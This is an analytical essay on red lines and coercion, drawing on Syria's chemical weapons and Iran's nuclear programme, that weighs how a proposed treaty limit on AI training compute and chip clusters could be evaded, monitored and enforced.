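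The OPCW investigators have confirmed no Syrian use of sarin after that strike, but they found that the air force went on using chlorine. It dropped a chlorine cylinder on Saraqib in February 2018, and on 7 April it dropped two on Douma, where 43 people were killed. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at a research centre and two storage sites. The United States, citing its own evidence, said that Syria carried out another chlorine attack in May 2019, but the investigators had not attributed any attack after Douma to Assad's government by the time it fell.

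The 2017 strike may therefore have deterred sarin but not chlorine, and the 2018 strike may have deterred both. But Assad's forces took Douma within days of the chlorine attack and soon controlled most of the country, so they had less reason to use gas. In *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* (2026), Quillen reviews a book of the same name by Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf, who also connect the end of the attacks with Assad's apparent victory. They argue that he used gas when he feared losing power. Quillen points out that Assad nevertheless used none in 2024 as the rebels closed in on Damascus. Moran, Bowen and Knopf reply that his army collapsed too quickly.

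### Three readings of the same events

The harshest critics say the threat failed and that other governments noticed. The National Interest's *Doing Red Lines Right*, written before the outcome was known, argued that the line had already failed whatever happened next, because its purpose was to prevent the use of gas. This is hard to dispute. It is much harder to establish that the failure made other governments bolder. Bruno Tertrais (2018), in *Syria*, reports that Hollande's advisers believed the failure had encouraged Putin to act in Ukraine and emboldened Iran and North Korea. He also says that the Gulf states began to doubt American protection.

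Russia seized Crimea about six months after Obama turned to Congress, so the timing fits the idea that his retreat encouraged the invasion. But Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush was president, and he was not seen as reluctant to use force. Obama had never threatened to fight for Crimea, and Putin cared about it far more than Americans did, which by Press's reasoning would be enough to explain Putin's confidence. Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme in November 2013, three months after Ghouta, when the retreat should have made it boldest. North Korea had carried out three nuclear tests before Obama backed down. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that states that back down face more challenges, which gives some reason to expect that Obama's retreat would invite them. But their result is an average over many disputes, so it can't show that his retreat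 caused any one invasion.

The evidence of damage is stronger among the governments directly involved. France had prepared to attack alongside the United States, which changed its mind on the day of the planned strike. Assad learned that he could probably use small amounts of gas without being bombed, and he acted on that for years.

Obama's defenders say the threat achieved more than bombing could have. Missiles could have punished Assad but could not have removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. General Martin Dempsey, the senior American military officer, had told Congress in July 2013 that securing the chemical weapons by force would take thousands of troops, cost more than a billion dollars a month, and still leave some of the weapons outside American control. Obama said he was "very proud" of not striking, and his officials credited the threat of force with opening the way to a diplomatic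 solution, as Singh (2016) recounts in *Red Line Revisited*. But one of Obama's former advisers on the Middle East thought he should have attacked.

The deal is also hard to explain without the threat, since Assad offered nothing until American warships were in position. Harvey and Mitton argue in *Fighting for Credibility* that American threats were believable because the United States had used force against weaker opponents before, including in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq. On this account, reputation helped Obama in September 2013, even if his hesitation hurt him later. Even Tertrais, who regards the decision not to strike as a disastrous retreat, thinks Assad would probably have used much more sarin if Western governments had done nothing.

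But Assad got good terms. An article from the Washington Institute called the outcome "a brilliant victory" for him, because he controlled the pace of the removal and the United States needed him in power to complete it. He also kept some sarin, or the means of making it. *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (Bowen, Knopf and Moran, 2020) calls the disarmament a partial success, which seems right.

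The remaining interpretation is that the line was defined so loosely that small attacks did not cross it. Quillen writes that Assad was left wondering where the line was, because his repeated use of chlorine drew so little response. In 2019 Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend counted 336 chemical attacks during the war, nearly all by the government and about 90% after Ghouta. Most involved chlorine and killed few people or none.

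Obama's phrase "whole bunch" can't explain all of this, because he had dropped it by December 2012, before almost every known attack, and the later wording covered small attacks too. Assad seems to have learned the real limit from how the United States and its allies responded to each attack. For years, that limit was somewhere between an attack with one chlorine cylinder and a mass killing with sarin.

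### Why he disarmed after he had not been deterred

Political scientists usually expect compellence to be harder than deterrence, because a leader who gives in to a compellent threat does so publicly. Knopf told Middlebury, where he teaches, that in Syria "exactly the opposite happened".

One explanation is that the threat had become more specific. In August 2012 Obama had spoken of "enormous consequences" without naming any. A year later he had announced a decision to strike, moved destroyers into range and asked Congress for authority. A Senate committee had approved a resolution that limited the operation to 90 days and ruled out ground troops. The more specific threat partly worked after the vague one had failed, which supports those who favor naming the response.

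But too much else changed for this to settle the matter. Congress looked likely to refuse to authorize the strike, so the strike became less probable as it became better defined. Kerry had also promised on 9 September that it would be "unbelievably small". If Assad had believed him, he would have had little reason to give up his most powerful weapons. Assad or the Russians may still have feared that a small strike would lead to a larger war, which is what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance".

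Moran, Bowen and Knopf put more weight on what Assad wanted. They criticize what they call "resolve plus bombs", in which a government focuses on showing that it is willing to attack and neglects the target's motives and need for assurance. The same threat could fail in August and succeed in September, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in August Assad valued keeping his hold on Damascus at 100 units, thought gas was essential to it, and would lose 10 units from a limited air strike. Even a certain strike would not deter him from using gas. Then suppose that in September he would lose only 5 units by giving up his declared stock, because Russia was now protecting his government and he could still use chlorine. He would disarm if he thought the chance of a strike was more than one in two.

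In the authors' account, Russia's backing gave Assad the assurance that the United States couldn't. He had watched Muammar Gaddafi give up Libya's weapons of mass destruction programmes in 2003 and lose power in 2011 with NATO's help. He had no reason to trust an American promise, particularly from a president who had called on him to step down.

Assurance can also be excessive. The book suggests that Trump, by focusing on the Islamic State instead of Assad, led Assad to think the threat of force had faded. On 30 March 2017, five days before the attack on Khan Shaykhun, Trump's ambassador to the UN said that removing Assad was no longer a priority. That remark can't be the whole explanation, because the first sarin attack on Ltamenah came six days before it. Quillen objects that the book's three factors, credibility, motives and assurance, can together explain any outcome afterwards but predict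 very little.

### Tertrais on vague lines and vague responses

The French strategist Tertrais distinguishes a vague line from a vague response, which critics of Obama often confuse. In *Drawing Red Lines Right* (2014), he advised against being vague about both at once, as Obama had been in August 2012. The historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Michaels quotes, thinks deterrence works best with both an unambiguous line and clear messages to the target "about what will happen" if he crosses it.

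Obama's statement of December 2012 satisfied Tertrais's rule but not Freedman's, and it also failed. It would be unfair to blame Tertrais's rule for the failure, because a clear line with an open response still depends on some response, and the small attacks that followed brought no visible penalty.

France's experience shows what can go wrong with a more exact threat. In May 2017 President Emmanuel Macron, with Putin beside him, said that "any use of chemical weapons" in Syria would bring reprisals and an "immediate response". Reports of chlorine attacks multiplied that winter. France launched an international partnership against the use of chemical weapons in January 2018, but it did not retaliate. Tertrais explained why in March 2018. Chlorine use is harder to prove than sarin use because some of chlorine's effects resemble those of ordinary explosions. When troops fire chlorine from the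 ground, it is difficult to tell where it came from or what to hit in return. Nobody was sure that the recent attacks had killed anyone, and France preferred not to act without the United States.

On 2 March 2018 Macron's office restated the red line as "proven use of chemical means resulting in the death of civilians". This added two conditions, proof and deaths, which signalled that some chemical attacks would go unpunished. Tertrais warns that any red line can look like permission for whatever falls below it. But France was prepared to carry out the narrower threat, and six weeks later, after the deaths at Douma, it joined the air strikes.

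Macron would have done better to start with the narrower line, or to attach a smaller penalty to attacks that didn't cross it. His first version was clearer and more principled, but Assad learned to discount it with each chlorine attack Macron left unpunished.

### Small violations, blame and the removal of chips

A compute ban that threatened only drastic measures would probably fail in the same way. Few leaders would bomb a country over 300 undeclared chips, just as none bombed Syria over a chlorine cylinder that injured a dozen people. If the violation went unpunished, the violator would learn that the real limit was higher than the written one. The enforcers could avoid this with the small, regular penalties that Schelling preferred, such as a three-month halt in chip deliveries for each violation. They would also have to say whether several small violations would count as a large one.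 No one specified this for chlorine attacks, and Assad's forces could make hundreds of them, each too minor to justify a war.

Assigning blame in Syria took far longer than deciding to strike. The UN inspectors who confirmed the sarin at Ghouta had no authority to say who had fired it. The joint team with that authority reported on Khan Shaykhun more than six months after the American missiles landed. Russia then ended the team's mandate with a Security Council veto. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to create their own investigative team, which no single country could veto. Its report on Douma did not appear until January 2023. Governments that wanted to act within a week had to rely on their own intelligence, which other countries could refuse to believe.

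Blame should be easier to assign for a large data centre than for a chemical attack, because the data centre stays in one place on some government's territory. It will often be harder to establish who is using it, since a company can rent its chips to a customer abroad. A body that rules on this would need to decide within days and by majority vote. The Executive Council that MIRI proposes would decide by consensus, so either superpower could block it, as Russia blocked the joint team.

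Syria also shows that a threat can lead to a negotiated removal of what it forbids. Chips would in some ways be easier to remove than sarin. They aren't poisonous, inspectors could seal them or cut off their power within a day, and the coalition could compensate the owner by buying them. But inspectors can remove only what they know about, and Assad kept part of his arsenal by leaving it out of his declaration. With chips, inspectors could check the declaration against manufacturers' sales records, at least for chips that hadn't been smuggled.

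Syria's chemical weapons left by ship because Russia wanted to avoid an American attack and had enough influence over Assad to get him to agree. China might play the same role for North Korea. China and the United States have no protector to reassure them, so their assurance would have to come from inspections of both sides.

The coalition would also have to agree on penalties for cheating before the removal began. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the Syrian deal said the Council would impose measures if Syria violated it, but imposing them required another vote. When the United States, Britain and France proposed sanctions over chlorine use in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. By then, ships had long since removed the declared stock, and little leverage remained except force.

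## Can a compute limit be drawn exactly and watched?

Assad learned where the American limit lay by using small amounts of gas and seeing what happened. A limit on computing power seems harder to probe because it is an exact number, such as 10^24 operations for a training run. But a state can still get around an exact limit, or exceed it where nobody is monitoring.

### How states get round red lines

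Dan Altman's *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) studies how states take what others have warned them not to take. Most theories of crises, including Schelling's, are about which side convinces the other that it is willing to fight. Altman thinks that often one side instead draws red lines and the other looks for gaps in them, hoping to take as much as it can without openly attacking anyone.

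Strategists call a gain made this way a fait accompli. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains it with an armed robber who wants a man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force) or threaten to shoot unless he hands it over (coercion). He can also grab the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli. Russia made that bet in Crimea in 2014. A fait accompli works only for limited aims, because the victim has to prefer the loss to a fight.

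States have gained territory far more often by seizing it than by threatening a neighbour into giving it up. Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 took place where the line was unclear, on a disputed stretch of border or an island between two countries. He counts 36 seizures of islands. Only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim.

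Altman's figures are a poor guide to how often states would cheat on a compute limit, though his account of where they look for gaps is more useful. Most of his cases involve small islands or remote borderland, as the security website War on the Rocks observes. A state that grabs an island holds it in plain view, whereas one training an illegal model would want to keep it secret until it had finished. Third countries could also ignore the loss of someone else's island, but MIRI argues for a ban on the grounds that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

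He argues that a line invites a fait accompli if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. Only the declaration marks an arbitrary line. Everyone can see the difference between using a nuclear weapon and not using one, but a training run of 1.1 × 10^24 operations produces much the same model as one of 0.9 × 10^24.

A line is imprecise if neither side can locate it. In 2021 President Biden's envoy for Iran said the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear programme got "too close for comfort", as Brewer and Miller recount in *A Redline for Iran?*. Iran could only guess how close that was.

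If a line is incomplete, the target can obey it and still get what it wants. In September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it to mark the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to make a weapon quickly. Iran stayed below the line by converting part of its stock into material for reactor fuel, but it also installed thousands more centrifuges, which would let it produce the remaining uranium it needed faster. Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line because of a preference for tangible indicators, which also distorted Cold War arms control.

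Scher and colleagues cite two older treaties as precedents for a numerical limit, and both had this kind of trouble. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, so navies competed in building large cruisers until another treaty limited those too. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the United States had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations that many seismologists doubted. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on better ways to measure the tests.

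A compute limit is precise. It is also arbitrary, but so are speed limits, and this probably won't stop it from working. The harder problems are whether it is complete and whether anyone can verify it. Even a line with none of the four weaknesses can fail, and Altman warns that a clear declaratory policy "is no panacea". He often prefers tripwires, such as the Western troops in Berlin. Resident inspectors might act a little like a tripwire, since a violator would have to expel or deceive them.

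In February 2022, as Russian troops massed near Ukraine, *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers 2022) pointed out that an adversary can ignore a red line, and Russia invaded later that month. The paper also advised against imposing sanctions before an invasion, because Russia would then have less to lose by invading. Similarly, if a coalition cut off a suspect's chips before finding a violation, the suspect would have less to lose by breaking the compute limit.

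### The numbers in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose limiting both training and hardware. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations must report it in advance, hand over the code and give inspectors access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Runs above 10^24 operations require an exemption, which the coalition's technical body can grant for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

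A lower ceiling of 10^23 operations applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model, mainly because of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them. The coalition couldn't recall those copies, but it could try to stop people from improving them much.

The hardware limit is 16 H100-equivalents. Any larger group of chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would break this rule by accident.

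The hardware limit is meant to make illegal training impractically slow on unmonitored chips. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40% of an H100's peak. Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 operations. The same calculation gives the other times below.

| Total operations | Rule above this level | Time on 16 chips | Time on 200 chips |
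|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Training needs inspectors' approval | 18 days | 35 hours |
| 10^23 | No post-training | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| 10^24 | No training without an exemption | 5 years | 145 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen chips would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, because they assume that developers keep the chips busier and use less precise arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast. Even two years is a long time to keep a project secret. But nobody monitors groups of chips below the hardware limit, so someone with sixteen chips could pass 10^22 operations in a few weeks without telling anyone.

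Two hundred chips are a bigger problem. They would cost about $6 million at 2025 prices and draw about 140 kilowatts before cooling, a load that could pass for an ordinary factory's. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They aren't sure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A cluster of 200 could therefore escape notice for the 145 days it needs. In the earlier example, where the loss is four times the gain and a response stops the project, no threat can deter a target if monitors catch fewer than a fifth of violations.

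That illegal run wouldn't be dangerous in itself, at least with 2025 methods. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the level they expect to be dangerous because nobody knows exactly where that level is. A wider margin gives enforcers more time to react, but it also makes the first violations look trivial, so it is harder to persuade a government that they justify an air strike.

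The draft ties its numbers to the use of force more firmly than the phrase "aimed at" in Article XII suggests. Under Article II, unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to have that aim. A government caught training a model with 2 × 10^24 operations couldn't excuse itself by saying it wanted a better translation program. The presumption doesn't cover the chip limit, so a government caught with 200 chips could still claim an innocent purpose if there were no evidence of training.

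### Steps too small to punish

Salami tactics take advantage of the fact that each step does much less harm than all the steps together. The phrase comes from Hungary in the 1940s, where the communist leader Mátyás Rákosi is said to have boasted of cutting away his opponents slice by slice.

Suppose launching an air strike would do the coalition 100 units of harm, and a forbidden project advances in twenty steps that each do 10 units of harm. The whole project would do twice as much harm as a strike, but no single step does enough to justify one. If a strike can undo the earlier steps, the coalition should strike after the eleventh, when the accumulated harm has reached 110. If a strike can only prevent the next step, the coalition never strikes, because it compares 10 with 100 every time.

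Chips are mostly the first kind of case. A state might add them eight at a time, but inspectors who had tolerated each addition could still take all of them away at once. Trained models and research findings are the second kind, since the owner may have copied them anywhere. Salami tactics should therefore work better for improving a model than for assembling a cluster.

States seize territory in repeated small slices less often than is commonly thought. Altman's data since 1918 include only a few examples, among them Germany in the 1930s and the rival claimants to the Spratly Islands. Most states that seize land do it once and stop. But adding a few chips to a server room is much less conspicuous than moving soldiers across a border, and a company may do it for ordinary commercial reasons.

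Scher and colleagues anticipated some of the obvious ways to evade the limit in small pieces. A developer might put sixteen chips in each of thirteen buildings and train one model on all 208. This would be illegal because the draft counts chips as a single cluster if they share a site, have fast enough links between them or work together on one job. But an inspector who visited one of the buildings would see a legal number of chips, so somebody would have to notice the traffic between the buildings to prove a violation.

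A developer might also claim to be doing fewer operations by using less precise arithmetic. The draft blocks this by counting the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

Splitting training into successive runs is harder to rule out. The draft caps each post-training run at 10^23 operations, but its definition of a run doesn't say whether to add together successive runs on the same model. If each counted separately, ten runs of 9 × 10^22 operations would add up to nearly 10^24. Inspectors would have to approve each of these runs, so they could refuse the later ones. But runs just below 10^22 wouldn't need approval, and a hundred of those would also add up to nearly 10^24. A cumulative limit for each model would close this gap in the rules, but to enforce it inspectors would need a reliable history of every model.

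### How the danger moves below the line

A fixed limit on operations allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding better training methods and better data. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 6 × 10^24 operations today would take about 10^24 a year from now. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold.

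If the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of six each year, it falls by a factor of 100 in about 2.6 years. At a factor of three each year, this takes 4.2 years. A developer could then stay within the 10^24 limit and reproduce a model that first took 10^26 operations.

The hardware limit would also become less effective over time. At the speed assumed above, sixteen chips perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. After three and a half years of sixfold annual progress, that would be enough to train a model that now takes 10^26. To keep hidden chips from achieving more than they can today, the coalition would have to lower its limit from sixteen chips to about three after one year, and to less than one after two. Inspectors would then be looking for individual machines in offices and homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers,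 and think it would be wrong to try.

These figures describe how quickly existing abilities come to need less compute. Nobody knows how many operations a superintelligence would take, and the figures can't be used to estimate it. With sixfold progress a year, the 10^24 limit would last more than seven years if a superintelligence needed 10^30 operations with today's methods, but less than four if it needed 10^27.

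Better training methods also make violations harder to judge from a distance. Outsiders who didn't know how efficient a foreign laboratory had become would overestimate the number of operations used to train its models, and might wrongly accuse it of a violation. Inspectors who could read the training records would have a much better basis for an accusation.

### Would a ban on research slow this?

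Scher and colleagues want to ban research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. They consider such bans a bad idea in most fields, but argue that without them, better algorithms would keep making AI more capable. They worry less about steady yearly gains than about sudden ones. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another jump like that could arrive with little warning, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing.

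They expect a ban to be enforceable partly because few people can do this work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for experts who stop publishing. Training runs above 10^22 operations would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list, so a developer who tried a forbidden technique at that scale would have to hide it from inspectors reading the code.

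A compute limit would also slow research directly, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Without large clusters, they could still test a method on a small model but often couldn't tell whether it would work on a big one. Progress might fall well below sixfold a year even if some people ignored the ban. If it fell to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold reduction in the compute needed would take eleven years instead of 2.6.

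The small number of experts is less reassuring now than when Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025. The draft lets people keep running existing models, and those models now do a growing share of AI research. A government with a large, legal data centre could set thousands of copies to work on better algorithms without training anything. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a model that could automate much of AI development would require controls on its use as well as on training. Inspectors would then have to look at what people asked their models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

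Evidence of forbidden research is also a weak justification for using force, because a government can truthfully say that a mathematician was working on mathematics. The research ban would probably do more to slow the danger than to help anyone prove a violation.

### A line at automated AI research

The enforcers could instead forbid the ability that worries them. For example, Hendrycks and Khoja defended a red line for MAIM at "intelligence recursion", which means AI research with no human involvement.

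David Abecassis tested this idea in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) against seven conditions for deterrence. The line must be drawn so that nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and the deterrer must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The deterrer must also be able and willing to carry out its threat, and the target must believe both. The threatened consequences must outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the target must be the kind of actor that weighs gains against losses.

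A line drawn at automated research best meets the first condition, because it is close to the danger. Making its AI more efficient would bring a state to this line sooner, whereas the same gains could help it stay under a compute limit. But Abecassis thinks reacting so late leaves almost no margin for error. The same models can write ordinary software and design their successors, so a state could switch from permitted to forbidden work before anyone responded.

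The line is also hard to monitor and explain. AI's contribution to research grows gradually, and Abecassis expects states to use salami tactics, advancing in small steps, none of which clearly crosses the line. Even developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after the main training run. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge all this from a distance. Inspections would help, but MAIM's supporters expect states to secure them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because rivals would need the inspections to know when to make the threat.

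He would draw the line earlier, at chip factories or large data centres. Inspectors can find those, and states that signed a treaty would have accepted inspections from the start. The coalition could also more easily show that it was able to carry out its threat, because a data centre is a building with the chips inside, but it would be harder to show that it was willing. Many voters would support destroying a machine on the verge of superintelligence, but far fewer would support bombing a building because of what someone might train there in three years.

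In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that physical signs of AI progress, such as compute, chips and data centres, can mislead because progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a new design that needed few chips. Arnold adds that closer observation is also risky, because a spy who can check on a rival's progress can often steal the results.

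His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised American officials by doing so much with relatively little computing. It is a good argument against a high limit but a weaker one against a low limit. R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill but above MIRI's 10^24 ceiling. To comply with MIRI's ceiling, its developers would have had to cut computing by another factor of four, which takes less than a year at recent rates of improvement.

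Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the interviewees disagreed about whether governments should set red lines for it. One forecaster said that the more concrete a line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a test score is easy to check, but a model might pass the test without being able to run a research project, or fail it and still be able to run one.

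Another researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Several preferred mandatory reporting, so that governments could see what was happening and decide later what to do. The interviews can't show how common these views are, because the sample was not random and most people invited declined. The questions were about automated research, not compute, though the complaint about exact lines applies to both. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves. If they are right, a red line at automated research will become harder to monitor as it becomes more important.

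### Moving the line

A coalition could try to keep an exact limit and change it as methods improved. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training and cluster size, and the boundaries of forbidden research, when waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval.

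Suppose someone discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the operations, and the technical body lowers the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 the same day. A laboratory with an approved run of 5 × 10^23 is now at five times the limit, though it has broken no rule. Inspectors are already at the site and can tell it to stop, so a declared run poses little risk of misunderstanding. But if the technical body also cut the hardware limit from sixteen chips to eight, small companies all over the world would be in violation, and many of them wouldn't know. A government might not know about the violations either until another government accused it.

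A sudden tenfold cut in the limit would also reveal to every government that a method needing less compute existed, and some would start looking for it. If the technical body kept quiet to protect the secret, the old limit would no longer be effective.

Few governments would go to war over a limit that was three weeks old and might lapse the following week. The coalition could treat emergency changes as orders to pause, give owners a short period to report their chips, and keep its severe penalties for anyone who refused. That would reduce the risk of punishing people who were trying to comply, but it would also give a secret project the same period to finish.

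The coalition could communicate its ceiling more easily by publishing a timetable, such as a sixfold cut every year, so that everyone knew the limit long in advance. But after three years the ceiling would be below 5 × 10^21 operations, which sixteen chips can perform in about eight days, and inspectors would be unlikely to find every group of chips that small. If a research ban held progress to 1.5-fold a year, the ceiling would have to fall only to about 3 × 10^23 over the same period. How long inspectors could rely on the ceiling, the easiest part of the agreement to verify, would therefore depend largely on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify.

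## Does naming military force make conflict more likely?

If inspectors can't be sure of catching violations, a coalition has to rely more on what it threatens to do about the ones it finds. Article XII of the MIRI draft lists military strikes on AI hardware as a possible response. Naming strikes in a treaty could make war more likely in four ways. A target that expects strikes may hide or fortify its data centres. It may attack first, or rush to finish its project before anyone can stop it. The governments that made the threat may feel bound to carry it out, which Sagan calls the commitment trap. And a government that wants to attack a neighbour for other reasons may use the clause as an excuse.

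Explicitly threatening military force could also prevent a war, if the threat reaches a leader who would otherwise have gone ahead, believing that nobody would act.

Iran is the best case for weighing these possibilities. Other governments have threatened it over its nuclear program for more than twenty years, both vaguely and explicitly, and Israel and the United States have bombed its nuclear sites in two wars since June 2025. But it is hard to separate the effects of the threats from those of the bombing, and supporters of Article XII hope it never leads to bombing.

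### Netanyahu's line

In the September 2012 United Nations speech where he held up his drawing of a bomb, Netanyahu said, "Red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war." He thought clear lines might have averted the Second World War and the invasion of Kuwait, the same two wars that Yudkowsky later cited.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1% in natural uranium to about 90% for a weapon. Reaching 20% takes most of the effort needed to reach 90%, and Iran was making 20% uranium, officially for a research reactor. Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran before it had enough for one bomb. He gave no figure, but analysts put his line at about 240 kilograms of 20% uranium in gas form. He also didn't say what Israel would do, though few people doubted he meant bombing.

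The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported on Iran every three months. Its figures for 20% uranium gas, rounded, were these:

| Report | Produced so far (kg) | Still held as gas (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 91 |
| November 2012 | 233 | 135 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 167 |
| August 2013 | 373 | 186 |
| November 2013 | 410 | 196 |

By early 2013 Iran had produced enough 20% enriched uranium to cross the 240-kilogram line, but it kept its stock below that limit by converting the rest. Under the interim agreement of November 2013, it stopped enriching uranium to 20%. By the following July it had diluted or converted all the remaining gas, and no war followed.

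This fits Netanyahu's claim imperfectly. Iran had begun converting its uranium before he spoke. It also wanted relief from sanctions, and in June 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek it. The line probably affected how much uranium gas Iran kept on hand, but it did nothing to limit the number of centrifuges. This episode is still the best evidence from Iran that clarity can prevent conflict, although Netanyahu was clear only about the limit and not about what the response would be if Iran crossed it.

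### Digging in

By then Iran had already started to fortify its programme. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that it was secretly building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran told the IAEA that it had chosen the site because of growing threats of military attack. The excuse was convenient, since a hidden plant would also be useful for making a bomb in secret, but it was plausible because Iran's main plant, at Natanz, was an obvious target.

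The threats that Iran complained of were mostly vague. American presidents had said for years that all options were on the table, and Iran started building underground without a list of those options. Publishing such a list may therefore add little to a target's wish to protect itself, but it could help the target decide how to do so. For example, the United States built a 14-tonne bomb for deeply buried sites, and an engineer who knows which bomb to expect can work out how deep to build.

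Hiding can cancel the benefit of a more credible threat. Suppose that a response would stop the violator's project and that the violator would lose four times as much from the response as it would gain from completing the project. The threat then deters only if dq, the violator's estimate of the chance of suffering the response, exceeds 0.2. At first, monitors have a 60% chance of finding a secret cluster (d), and the violator thinks a discovery has a 50% chance of leading to a response (q), so dq is 0.3 and the threat deters. The coalition then names air strikes and convinces everyone that it would carry them out, which raises q to 80%. If the violator can disperse its chips well enough to cut d to 20%, dq falls to 0.16 and the threat no longer deters.

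A data centre is harder to bury than a centrifuge hall because it gives off so much heat. Dispersal is probably the greater danger, because a few hundred chips fit in one lorry.

### The threat of 2025

Netanyahu's line did not force him into war when Iran crossed it. Iran had accepted strict limits on enrichment in 2015, and Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018. In April 2021 an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time. By the spring of 2022 it held more 20% uranium than Netanyahu's line allowed, and enough 60% uranium for one bomb if enriched further. Netanyahu was out of office at the time, but he returned that December, and Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants until 2025.

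In March 2025, Trump told NBC that "there will be bombing" if Iran didn't make a deal, and he gave its leaders about sixty days to negotiate. His demand was much less clear than his threat. In April, his envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could keep enriching uranium to a low level, then said the next day that it had to stop altogether.

Between early February and the middle of May, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew from about 275 kilograms to 409. Iran may have wanted a better bargaining position, or it may have been shortening the time it needed to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies still thought Iran had not decided to build one. The explicit threat may have helped bring Iran to the talks, but it did not slow enrichment.

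Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and Trump remarked that it was day 61. The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The deadline may have put pressure on Trump, but Israel started the war, and it had military reasons for attacking then. It had destroyed much of Iran's air defence the previous autumn and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon.

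Iran's leaders seem to have been caught off guard, since Israel killed several senior Iranian commanders at home on the first night. Clear threats should prevent this kind of misjudgement, but it happened even after an American president had promised on television that there would be bombing. The date set for more talks had suggested that there was still time, and Israel wanted surprise. Any state that means to destroy movable equipment has the same interest, so although a treaty can make the general threat clear years ahead, nobody should count on a clear final warning.

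### What inspectors can still see

Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. By the agency's usual measure, the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran now knows for certain where it is.

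The IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution calling for more information about the uranium. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that past attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

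The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel, American bases and Arab states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz.

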